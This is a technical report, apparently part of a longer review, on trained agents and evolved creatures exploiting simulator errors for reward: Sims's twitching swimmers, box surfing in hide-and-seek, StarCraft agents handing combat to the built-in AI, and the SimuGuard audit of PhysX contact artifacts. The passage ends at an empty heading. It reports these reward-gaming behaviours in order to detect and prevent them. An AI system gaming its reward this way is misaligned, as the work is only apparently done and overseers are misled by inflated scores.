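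A replay with stricter solver settings can give false reassurance, because it removes the reward a policy gains from integration error but not the reward it gains from an extrapolated vapour pressure. To expose the second kind of exploit, engineers have to change the formula, for example by substituting constants fitted to the temperatures the policy reaches or by running a second property package. They could identify which formulas were used outside their fitted range by recording the temperature, pressure and composition of every property call during the replay.

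### Trained agents and property ranges

The published studies of trained agents in process simulators report no exploit of a property formula, though some gave their agents more opportunity than others. Midgley copied the property settings for both test problems from example files for the ChemSep simulator and let the agent choose each column's pressure. The agent could therefore run the columns at temperatures the examples never used, and the paper states no limits for the formulas.

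Gao gave the agent less opportunity for this. The agent could set a heater's outlet temperature only between 278 K and 330 K, the lowest boiling point among the chemicals, and each column's number of stages and reflux ratio were fixed. Such limits keep an agent near conditions for which data exist, but they also exclude some designs that might have been better.

According to the description, the second column in Gao's best design separates methanol and water, delivering pure water at the top and a mixture of the two at the bottom. Methanol should leave at the top instead, because it is more volatile than water and the two form no azeotrope. Either a swapped label or a property error that reversed the volatilities would explain this result. Gao calls the design "still far from a realistic engineering solution" for other reasons and does not comment on the water. Recalculating the column with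 measured methanol-water data would show which explanation is right and whether the profit depended on this result.

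## Simulated creatures and robots that exploited physics engines

Exploits in process simulators are still only constructed examples, but researchers who evolve creatures or train robots in physics engines have recorded real exploits since the 1990s. A physics engine is a program that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. Most of the creatures existed only in simulation, so nobody could see them fail in the real world. The evidence that they relied on errors is that their movements were physically impossible and that different movements evolved after programmers fixed the engine.

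### Karl Sims's swimmers and jumpers

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims of the computer company Thinking Machines evolved creatures made of jointed blocks. His program generated random bodies and controllers, scored each creature in a short simulation, and copied the best ones with random changes to make the next generation. The score, called fitness, has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning, so selecting for it also favours creatures that exploit simulator errors.

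*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes two exploits from this work. Sims's simulator at first used explicit Euler integration, which worked well for typical motion but built up errors when bodies moved fast. When he selected for swimming, some creatures gained free energy from these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, and swam at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping, some creatures exploited a fault in the collision code by knocking two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, which threw them into the air. After Sims patched such faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

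The simulator that Sims described in 1994 had replaced Euler's method with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that adapted its step size to its estimated error, typically taking one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. It also shortened a step if two bodies overlapped too far. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, or even round-off errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, lists a video of outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

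When Sims scored creatures on average speed over the ground, some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. They exploited the score rather than an error in the physics, since a real tower would fall too. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

### How explicit Euler gives a twitching body energy

An undamped oscillator, such as a weight on a frictionless spring, shows where the swimmers' energy came from. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity, w its frequency in radians per second and h the time step. Explicit Euler calculates

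new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The square of the amplitude is x² + (v/w)². Inserting the new values makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

new amplitude² = (1 + (hw)²) × old amplitude²

The true amplitude is constant, but at every step explicit Euler multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + (hw)²) and the energy by 1 + (hw)². Implicit Euler divides them by the same factors. The table gives the energy, starting from 1, after one simulated second with a step of 0.001 seconds.

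| Cycles per second | Explicit Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 0.02 |

The energy grows at roughly hw² per second, so a tenfold increase in frequency makes it grow about a hundred times as fast. A simulator can therefore look accurate for ordinary strokes but add a lot of energy to a rapid twitch.

A creature's joint is not a free oscillator, but a controller that always pushes the joint back towards its centre acts like a spring. The water meanwhile takes energy away. If the spring has stiffness k, the water exerts a drag of b times the velocity and the moving part has mass m, the oscillation grows under explicit Euler when

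hk > b

A small part has little surface for the water to act on, so b is small and the part easily meets this condition. Its low mass also makes the energy grow faster. With a time step of 0.001 seconds and enough drag to remove 63 per cent of the energy in a second, any oscillation faster than about five cycles per second gains more energy from the integrator than it loses to the water. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Sims's runs.

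A more accurate integrator greatly reduces the energy error. With steps of 1/150 of a second, the short end of Sims's typical range, explicit Euler would multiply the energy of an undamped twitch at ten cycles per second by more than 30 billion in one second. The classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method would change it by about 1 per cent over the same time.

Implicit Euler adds false damping, which would have slowed the twitching swimmers, so selection would not have favoured them. The creatures benefited from false energy because they were selected for movement. A policy that controls a plant is usually rewarded for holding conditions steady, so false damping helps it, as in the unstable reactor.

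### Long steps, overflowing numbers and exploding bodies

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a later experiment in which the creatures influenced the time step itself. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long a step it could use and gave longer steps to robots with fewer cells. Selection favoured robots with few cells. At the resulting long step, the bottom cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the collision. The engine then pushed them out with a force that supplied free energy, and the robots moved quickly across the ground by vibrating. The researchers increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum body size and changed the step calculation.

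The size of this gain depends on the same quantity, hw. Suppose the engine treats the ground as a spring of stiffness k, and a cell of mass m arrives at speed v just after a collision check. By the next check, the cell has sunk a distance hv without slowing down, so the spring holds an energy of ½k(hv)². The ratio of this energy to the cell's kinetic energy, ½mv², is h²k/m. This equals (hw)², where w is the frequency at which the cell would bounce on the spring, so doubling the time step quadruples the energy gained.

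In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop control software for a machine that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. An aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's number format and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as no stress. The result contributed to later work on finding software bugs with evolutionary search.

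Solver failures also appeared when others rebuilt Sims's system. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, used a commercial physics engine with steps of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures moved so violently that the solver that holds joints together failed to converge. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey do not report that exploding creatures won, but their fitness functions mostly rewarded movement, so scoring these runs would have risked rewarding the explosions.

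Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when the count passed a threshold or when body parts reached implausible speeds. Other engines they tried had similar weaknesses, and they concluded that evolutionary search would "almost inevitably" run into them. A process simulator's warnings could be used in the same way, but the threshold would have to be chosen carefully because many results that carry a warning are sound.

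### Agents that played hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in the physics engine MuJoCo. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 point per time step if all were out of sight, and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

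The first version of the playing area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. The missing edge was a design choice and involved no numerical error.

With the area enclosed, the hiders built shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there. According to the team's blog post, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the hiders also forced a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle.

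A contact solver lets bodies overlap slightly and then calculates forces to separate them. If a hard push drives a ramp far enough into a wall before those forces stop it, the solver may push the ramp out on the far side. This probably happened in the corner, where the ramp touched two walls at once.

After 380 million episodes, the seekers got round the locked ramps by bringing a box to a ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surfing" to the hiders' shelter. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and Baker and colleagues let them do this even when they were off the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore grip it and drag it along. A person on a real box could not do this, because they could only push themselves forward by pushing the box backwards.

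Box surfing is a case of model mismatch, because a modelling choice allowed a force that should not have existed and the engine calculated its effect correctly. A shorter time step would not change the behaviour, and removing it would require a rule that agents can push only against the floor. The ramp trick, by contrast, appears to depend on an artifact of the contact solver.

Replaying the ramp trick with a shorter time step or stricter solver settings would test this explanation, but no such replay appears to have been published. The result might still be ambiguous, because contact stiffness is a modelling choice. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists simplified contact models and numerical integration as separate sources of error. It notes that contact models can produce spurious forces and unstable grasps, while small integration errors can add up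 over long tasks.

The hiders eventually countered the surfing by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. The hiders thus partly blocked the exploit without any change to the physics. A plant policy usually trains without an opponent that gains from closing loopholes, so engineers have to find them themselves.

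OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its post that agents quite often exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways. The evidence does not show how often this happens, since Dharna and colleagues collected their 26 accounts because they were surprising, and most are researchers' own recollections.

### Noise as a remedy

Roboticists who wanted controllers to work on real machines tried adding noise to the simulation. For *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, and measured the simulator's parameters on the real robot. When they added noise carefully, controllers that evolved in the simulator behaved almost identically on the physical robot.

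Noise disrupts exploits that need precise timing or positions. For example, the policy that switches a heater in sync with the energy balance would gain nothing if random delays shifted half of its heating pulses by one time step.

The twitching swimmers' exploit would still work with such noise, because explicit Euler increases an oscillator's amplitude by the same factor whatever its position and velocity. Noise, like domain randomisation, also leaves errors in the property formulas unchanged.

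How well a controller transfers also depends on the type of noise. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* compared the standard model of sensor noise with one that combined independent and shared errors, so that the sensors' readings were correlated. Controllers transferred better with the combined model. A controller can reduce independent errors by averaging, since the mean of 100 readings has a tenth of the error of one. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the readings share, such as one caused by a change in the room's lighting or, in a plant, by drift in a reference voltage used by several thermometers.

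*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) uses a neural network to disturb the torques at a simulated humanoid's joints. The disturbances represent unmodelled physics that simple noise and randomised parameters, such as mass or friction, cannot reproduce. The tests include softer ground, unmodelled terrain and altered feet.

*ConCent* (2026) restricts the policy instead. The method takes one demonstration on a real robot, adjusts the simulated contact geometry until the object moves as it did in reality, and records the sequence of contacts. It then trains the policy to reproduce that sequence, partly to stop it from exploiting contacts that never occur in the real world. The restriction may also exclude useful contacts missing from the demonstration. Confining a plant policy to conditions in the plant's records could similarly exclude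 more profitable conditions.

### How far the parallel with plants holds

Physics engines and process simulators both advance in finite steps and calculate the reward from the simulated state. Feldt's brake controller scored well because the program calculated the wrong force. A policy controlling a column could likewise score well because the property package calculated the wrong purity. In both cases the reward function uses the wrong value, and only an independent calculation or measurement would correct it.

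Both kinds of program can also contain fallbacks that a policy triggers by accident and then learns to use. Dharna and colleagues report a case in which researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently, and the agents collected the reward. The rewards rose as the researchers had expected, and they discovered the trick only when they looked at the agents' behaviour. They changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. A policy could exploit a process simulator in a similar way if the simulator uses a default split between vapour and liquid when a flash calculation fails.

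Sims's controllers updated twice in every simulation step, so they could respond to each one. Plant policies act much more slowly. A policy that acts every five minutes in a simulator with half-second steps makes one decision per 600 steps. It cannot time its actions to individual steps, though a fast controller inside the simulator may. The policy is more likely to exploit conditions that keep producing a favourable error for as long as it holds them, such as those in the low-pressure vessel that gains energy.

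Rigid-body engines use constants such as mass and friction rather than the hundreds of fitted curves in a property package, so the closest documented case to a policy exploiting errors in those curves comes from a search for molecular structures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the lowest energy. It put all the atoms at the same point. After the model was patched, the next search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model gave excellent scores to impossible states, as an extrapolated property formula might. However, Punch's algorithm searched for a structure rather than training a control policy.

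Absurd results are also easier to see in a robot than in a plant, where a distillation column whose simulated product is a few percentage points too pure looks normal on a control-room display. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post by a researcher in evolutionary computation, describes a student who evolved a virtual soft robot. The fitness curve rose and levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The researcher knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The researcher warns that the same could happen in more opaque problems, where there is nothing so obvious to watch.

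## An audit that replays robot episodes with one solver setting changed

A contact error in a simulator can begin and end between two video frames, so a video may show an object flying out of a simulated robot's reach without showing what launched it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuGuard, a tool that finds such errors and tests whether they determined the outcome. The paper applies it to robot benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks on which researchers compare trained policies. A benchmark scores each attempt, or episode, as a success or a failure, so a failure caused by the simulator counts against the policy.

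The errors they traced mostly reduced the policies' reward, whereas the hide-and-seek agents gained from errors in their simulator. The study is therefore evidence about detecting artifacts and does not document an exploit. Other audits of robot benchmarks have not tested the physics. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined five benchmarks and found that a small model that could not read instructions came close to the best published scores on one of them.

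### How SimuGuard works

The main tests used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. It runs on NVIDIA's physics engine PhysX in steps of 4 milliseconds. In one episode, LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video together with its actions, put a can into a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure.

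SimuGuard records the commands to the robot's joints before every physics step, and the positions, velocities and contacts of all bodies after it. The recording does not disturb the simulation, as shown by a check in which 59 objects followed identical paths with and without recording.

The detector then looks for objects that start moving suddenly after a contact. Within 40 milliseconds of touching something, the object must be moving faster than 0.5 m/s and its velocity must jump by at least 0.35 m/s in a single step. Gravity alone would add only 0.04 m/s per step. The object must also travel at least 4 cm within the next 240 milliseconds, either in free flight or in violent contact with its container.

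Two further tests exclude motion with ordinary physical causes. An object that falls a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the detector keeps an event only if the object moved at more than 1.5 times that speed. After a 10 cm drop, for example, it ignores speeds up to 2.1 m/s. It also discards events in which the robot moved the object indirectly by moving another body, such as when it pushes a basket and the bread inside moves too.

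To replay an episode, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded joint commands from the first step. It can't start from a saved state partway through, because PhysX carries internal contact information from one step to the next and cannot save it. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* recommends restarting from the beginning for this reason. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, describes how restoring a recorded state makes the contacts start out slightly different, and how that difference can grow until a recorded demonstration no longer succeeds.

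Replays from the first step reproduced 96 failed episodes, or 2.42 million physics steps, down to the last recorded digit. SimuGuard also had to restore the commanded gripper opening, a value outside the physics that RoboTwin's success check uses. When it did not, only 7 of 12 bowl-stacking replays ended as recorded.

The last step is a rerun, which replays the episode with one setting changed. The most useful setting to change was the maximum speed at which PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart, which Zhou and colleagues limited to 1 m/s. They applied the limit from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so everything earlier matched the recording. A long version limited every body until the episode ended. A short version limited only the ejected object and removed the limit 0.2 seconds after the artifact.

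### Failures in the container tasks

Artifacts were concentrated in five tasks in which the robot puts an object into a thin-walled container or stacks bowls. LingBot-VA attempted these tasks 260 times.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an artifact | 19 | 40 |
| Episodes without an artifact | 197 | 4 |

The policy succeeded in 98 per cent of the episodes without an artifact and 32 per cent of those with one. In the other 45 tasks, only 12 of its 146 failures contained an artifact. A second policy, HyVLA, had artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the five tasks and in none of its 38 failures on six others.

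A clumsy placement might cause both an artifact and a failure, so these counts do not prove that the artifacts caused the failures. The reruns are better evidence. Of the 21 failures with an artifact in the can task, 18 became successes under the long version of the limit. But 14 also became successes when the can was ten times heavier, and 12 when the solver used more iterations, so a changed outcome means little on its own. The three changes differed more clearly in the can's median peak speed, which was 1.4 m/s with the limit, 3.7 m/s with the heavier can and 11.2 m/s with more iterations. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the short limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

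RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though these programs have access to the exact position of every object. The benchmark runs the demonstration first and tests a policy only on scenes where the demonstration succeeds. In the can task, it skipped 22 scenes. The failed demonstration contained an artifact in 16 of them, and 13 of those 16 demonstrations succeeded with the limit. The artifacts therefore also affected which scenes the benchmark used to test policies.

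### The cause: triangles that count as lines

PhysX builds the can and the basket from small convex pieces and calculates the distance between each pair. The algorithm narrows down the closest points using a series of triangles. If a triangle has almost no area, the program treats it as a line. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, does so when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres. For a right triangle with two equal legs of length L, the left side is L⁴, so the program discards every such triangle with legs shorter than about 1.9 cm. Many triangles on a thin basket wall are that small.

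After the program discards a valid triangle, the search can stop too early and return points that are not the closest. PhysX may then treat the far side of a wall piece as the contact surface and report the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap. In the episode with the flying can, PhysX reported a 27.5 mm overlap between two pieces that were 21 mm apart. The median reported overlap across 99 artifacts in the can task was 21.5 mm. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the median gap between the pieces was 15 mm.

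PhysX removes an overlap within one step if it can. Moving a can 21.5 mm in 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, close to the typical jump of 4.4 m/s in the recordings. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies created in an overlapping position may "explode" because of this rapid separation and recommends limiting the separation speed, but it does not mention falsely detected overlaps.

A test without a robot isolated this second stage. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap, and PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of cases. Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed this share. More solver iterations didn't change it either, but nearly doubled the exit speed, from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s. Solving the equations more accurately does not help when the input is wrong, as with an extrapolated vapour pressure. Limiting the separation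 speed to 0.1 m/s stopped all the ejections. MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over several steps, threw the can out in 5 per cent of cases.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which corresponds to legs of about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues tested the contact code outside the simulator with 20 false contacts and four real ones. The old version reported all 20 false contacts, while the version with the new threshold reported none of them and left the depth of the real contacts unchanged. The researchers then changed only this constant in RoboTwin's engine and had the policies attempt the tasks again.

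| | Released engine | Repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| – episodes with an artifact | 12 | 0 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| – episodes with an artifact | 40 | 1 |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |

LingBot-VA's gain is less certain than it looks. Of the 83 scenes it attempted in both engines, it succeeded in 8 only with the repaired engine and in 2 only with the released engine. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The artifacts also nearly disappeared, and HyVLA made a similar gain over more episodes, which makes the case much stronger.

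### Successes that contained an artifact

Sixteen of the 19 successful episodes with an artifact came from the can task, where an ejected can may fall back into the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed all 19 with the short limit, 10 failed.

Individually, those ten episodes resemble an exploit because their success depended on how the engine handled a false contact. However, the limit slows the ejection without removing the false contact, so it may have spoiled some placements that would have succeeded without any artifact. LingBot-VA also could not have learned the behaviour from its score. According to *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), which introduced the policy, it learned the RoboTwin tasks by imitating 27,500 demonstrations rather than maximising a reward.

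A policy trained for reward in the unrepaired engine would probably learn to keep objects away from thin walls, even where a real robot could safely put them, because the artifacts usually turned a success into a failure. This unnecessary avoidance would be a drawback of training with the artifacts, but it wouldn't count as exploiting them.

### Four ways to score the same policy

After an audit, a benchmark's success rate depends on how episodes with artifacts are counted. LingBot-VA's rate on the five tasks would be 75.8 per cent if all such episodes counted as failures and 98.5 per cent if they all counted as successes. Zhou and colleagues compare four rates within this range, each based on an assumption.

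| Score | LingBot-VA (%) | HyVLA (%) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count episodes as the benchmark recorded them | 83.1 | 90.0 | Every ejection is the policy's fault |
| Replay episodes with an artifact under the short limit | 87.3 | 91.0 | The policy would have kept to the recorded actions |
| Drop episodes with an artifact | 98.0 | 95.6 | They were as hard as the others |
| Run the policy again with the limit always on | 87.1 | 78.4 | The limit changes nothing else that matters |

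HyVLA leads on the recorded outcomes, but LingBot-VA leads when the affected episodes are left out. Leaving them out overstates a policy's performance if placements close to a wall are both harder and more likely to trigger the error.

A replay with fixed actions tests whether one recorded sequence of movements would have succeeded with a gentler separation. If the can comes to rest 2 cm to the left of its original position, the robot still reaches for the old place. Rerunning the policy instead lets it see the new position and correct its movements. A rerun measures how well the policy copes with the changed physics, but it does not explain the original failure, because the policy may also act differently for unrelated reasons.

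LingBot-VA chooses its actions partly at random. In three runs of the can task with identical physics, 15 of 37 scenes succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Zhou and colleagues also replayed the 21 failures up to one second before the artifact and then let the policy take over. It succeeded in 10 of them with the physics unchanged, and in 15 when the program capped the can's speed at 2 m/s. Without the unchanged-physics replays, an engineer might credit the cap with all 15 successes.

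A different drawback of running the policy with the separation limit always on is that the limit can change the task itself. LingBot-VA's success rate in a task that puts various objects into a basket fell from 90 to 50 per cent, although only two of the 20 original episodes had contained an artifact.

Zhou and colleagues use the replay rate as their main estimate because the replay changes only the physics of one object for 0.3 seconds. This estimate is probably too low, because the affected episodes with the can contained about four artifacts each and the short limit covers only the time around the first. When the limit lasts longer, the rate rises to 91.9 per cent. The repaired engine avoids the problem because it produces no ejection to correct for, and its 98 per cent is the most convincing figure.

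### Human review of the detector

Five robotics engineers watched 60 short clips from the can task without knowing where they came from. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 clips that the detector had selected and in none of the other 20, which included the fastest movements from episodes without an artifact. They also judged that the robot had been acting sensibly before the event in 38 of the 40 selected clips.

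The detector did much worse on two other benchmarks that use PhysX, RoboLab and *RoboDojo* (2026), the second of which tests policies both in simulation and on real robots. One member of the team watched 200 episodes from each, half flagged by the detector. Only 26 per cent of the flags on RoboLab and 30 per cent of those on RoboDojo were real artifacts, after weighting for how common each kind was. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid on the table and from objects that dropped at the start of an episode. The reviewer found one missed error among the 200 unflagged episodes from both benchmarks combined.

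Simple speed limits were not much better. A rule that flags any object moving faster than 1 m/s selected 43 per cent of RoboLab's episodes, but only a tenth of those were real artifacts. A speed threshold tuned on the reviewer's own labels did slightly better overall than SimuGuard, which used the same thresholds for every task. On these benchmarks, the detector is best used to choose episodes for a person to check.

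After the human review, the corrections on RoboLab were small. One policy's success rate rose from 28.1 to 28.5 per cent. Artifacts change a weak policy's score very little because most of its episodes would have failed anyway.

On two MuJoCo benchmarks, the detector found artifacts in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, all with speeds below 1.6 m/s. Separately, 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting positions had objects up to 38 mm deep inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushed the objects out before the policy began to act, and the scores barely changed.

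### Comparison with real robots

If the artifacts distort a benchmark, repairing the engine should bring the benchmark's ranking of policies closer to their ranking on real robots. Zhou and colleagues trained five policies, each on 100 real demonstrations per task, and tested them on a real two-armed robot. Each policy made 30 attempts at stacking bowls, stacking blocks and putting objects into a basket.

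| Policy | Released engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The rank correlation with the real robot, which is 1 for identical orders, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This is weak evidence because it rests on five policies, and the top four are only four successes apart on the robot. HyVLA's rank is also unstable, because its success rate over all 300 episodes in the repaired engine is 96.7 per cent. Using that rate would move it up to third and lower the correlation to 0.87.

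On *RoboDojo*, removing the artifacts did not change the ranking of eight policies, and the correlation with their published real-robot success rates stayed at 0.81. The detector had flagged 416 episodes, 14 per cent of the total, but only 10 of them were successes. The difference between that simulator and the real robots comes mostly from something other than these artifacts.

### What the audit cannot detect

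SimuGuard detects sudden, fast movement, so it can miss errors that act slowly or hold an object still. The reviewer found one error among the unflagged episodes, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule for such cases, which flagged 179 of 4,800 RoboLab episodes. In 10 of the 20 clips they checked, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. A policy could benefit from an object that sticks, though only 5 of the 179 episodes succeeded.

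The detector also tracks the objects in a task but not the robot's own energy, so it would probably have missed Sims's swimmers, which gained speed by twitching parts of their own bodies.

A rerun can test only the settings that someone thinks to change, and a fix may not work in another version of the same engine. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a graphics processor, which uses different contact code. That code also reports false overlaps at thin walls, but the triangle threshold does not contribute to them, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet found the cause.

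The audit also doesn't check whether the simulated objects resemble real ones. RoboTwin's can weighs 10 grams. When Zhou and colleagues increased this to 100 grams, LingBot-VA's success rate in the can task rose from 74 to 96 per cent. To know which rate is closer to the truth, one would have to weigh the can that a real robot would handle.

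## Fluid-flow and plasma solvers as training environments

Solvers for fluid flow and fusion plasmas resemble process simulators more closely than robot physics engines do. They solve balance equations for a continuous material over time, and much of their error comes from the grid, the time step and fitted formulas. A published warning about fluid-flow solvers predicts that policies will exploit such errors, but no measured case supports it. In fusion, policies trained in a solver with known weaknesses have controlled real machines without retraining.

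### How a flow solver can overstate an actuator's effect

A common task in flow control is to reduce the drag on a body by blowing and sucking fluid through small jets in its surface. A cylinder, for example, sheds vortices from alternate sides, and weakening them lowers the drag. The solver divides the space around the body into cells and calculates the velocity and pressure in each.

*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026), a review of the field from October, names numerical dissipation as one source of trouble. This is false friction that comes from the calculation and not from the fluid. The simplest scheme for moving fluid from cell to cell, first-order upwind, looks only at the neighbouring cell upstream. For fluid moving at speed c through cells of width Δx, with a time step Δt, the scheme adds a false viscosity of

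½ c Δx (1 − cΔt/Δx)

The viscosity added by the scheme lowers the effective Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by viscosity. A cylinder of diameter 1 in a flow of speed 1 and viscosity 0.001 has a Reynolds number of 1,000. With cells 0.02 wide and very short time steps, the scheme adds a viscosity of 0.01, ten times the real one, so the solver in effect simulates a Reynolds number of 91. With cells 0.05 wide, the Reynolds number falls to 38. A cylinder wake sheds vortices only above about 47, so in the coarser simulation the vortices disappear without any action from the jets.

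Better schemes add far less dissipation, but even a little can make a jet look stronger than it is. Suppose a disturbance in the real wake grows at a rate of 0.10 per unit of time, and the solver's dissipation reduces that rate by 0.06. A jet that reduces it by another 0.05 makes the disturbance decay in the simulation, but in the real wake the disturbance still grows at 0.05 and doubles every 14 time units. Reward functions in flow control often penalise the energy the jets use, so training favours the weakest jets that stabilise the simulated wake. In this example, training would settle on a jet that reduces the growth rate by just over 0.04, less than half of what the real flow needs.

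Pressure jumps across a shock wave over a distance much smaller than a cell, and accurate schemes produce false ripples beside the jump. Solvers suppress these ripples with a second device, a limiter, which makes the scheme cruder where the flow changes steeply. Minmod, a standard limiter, compares a cell's pressure with those of its two neighbours. If the pressures are 1.00, 1.02 and 1.10, the differences are 0.02 and 0.08, and the limiter uses the smaller one as the slope. If the left-hand pressure rises to 1.03, the differences have opposite signs and the limiter sets the slope to zero, which makes the scheme as dissipative as first-order upwind in that cell. A policy can therefore change the amount of dissipation by influencing the flow.

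Jagtap warns that a policy may stabilise a pattern of limiter switching or a smeared shock instead of a real flow structure. A solver typically spreads a shock over about three cells. In a hypothetical mesh with cells 1 mm wide near the front of a wing and 4 mm wide further back, a policy that pushes the shock backwards would spread the same pressure rise over about 12 mm instead of 3 mm. Air near a surface tends to separate from it when the pressure rises too steeply, so the gentler rise may keep the simulated flow attached and reduce the drag. Repeating the run with 1 mm cells everywhere would remove that benefit.

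Turbulence models cause errors that a finer grid does not remove. Many solvers represent the mixing caused by small eddies with an extra "eddy viscosity" instead of computing the eddies themselves. They calculate this viscosity from a formula whose constants researchers fitted to simpler flows, and a pulsing jet can create a flow unlike any of those. If the formula then gives too much mixing, the excess carries fast fluid towards the surface and keeps the flow attached, so the jet appears to have produced the attachment. This is the same borderline kind of artifact as a vapour-pressure formula used outside its fitted range, and researchers can test for it in the same way, by changing the formula rather than the solver settings.

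In all these examples the error depends on what the jets do, so it favours some policies over others.

### The evidence behind the warning

Jagtap writes that if a consistent numerical artifact gives an apparent gain in reward, "the agent will find and exploit it". The source cited for this, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016), describes research problems for machine learning in general, including reward hacking. The paper does not include a policy trained in a flow solver, and neither it nor Jagtap reports a measured exploit of one.

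The claim is still plausible, since Sims's swimmers did what it describes, but the evidence doesn't justify the word "will". Training may never reach the states where exploiting the artifact raises the reward, or a real improvement may raise it more.

Almost nobody has been able to check whether such policies exploit solver errors. According to Jagtap, the studies of learned control for shock oscillations on wings, flutter, hypersonic flow and scramjet fuel injection are all numerical, and none has moved its policy to an experiment. Jagtap describes one exception, in which Zong and colleagues used fast dedicated hardware to train a policy directly on a Mach 2 flow over a step, so there was no solver to exploit. Within about ten seconds, the policy had learned to increase mixing by 21.2 per cent.

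Training environments that need less computation may contain the same errors in a less visible form. Jagtap describes a study that trained its policy in a neural network imitating a hypersonic flow solver. The network learned from the solver's output, so it reproduced the solver's errors and added its own.

### The same cylinder in two solvers

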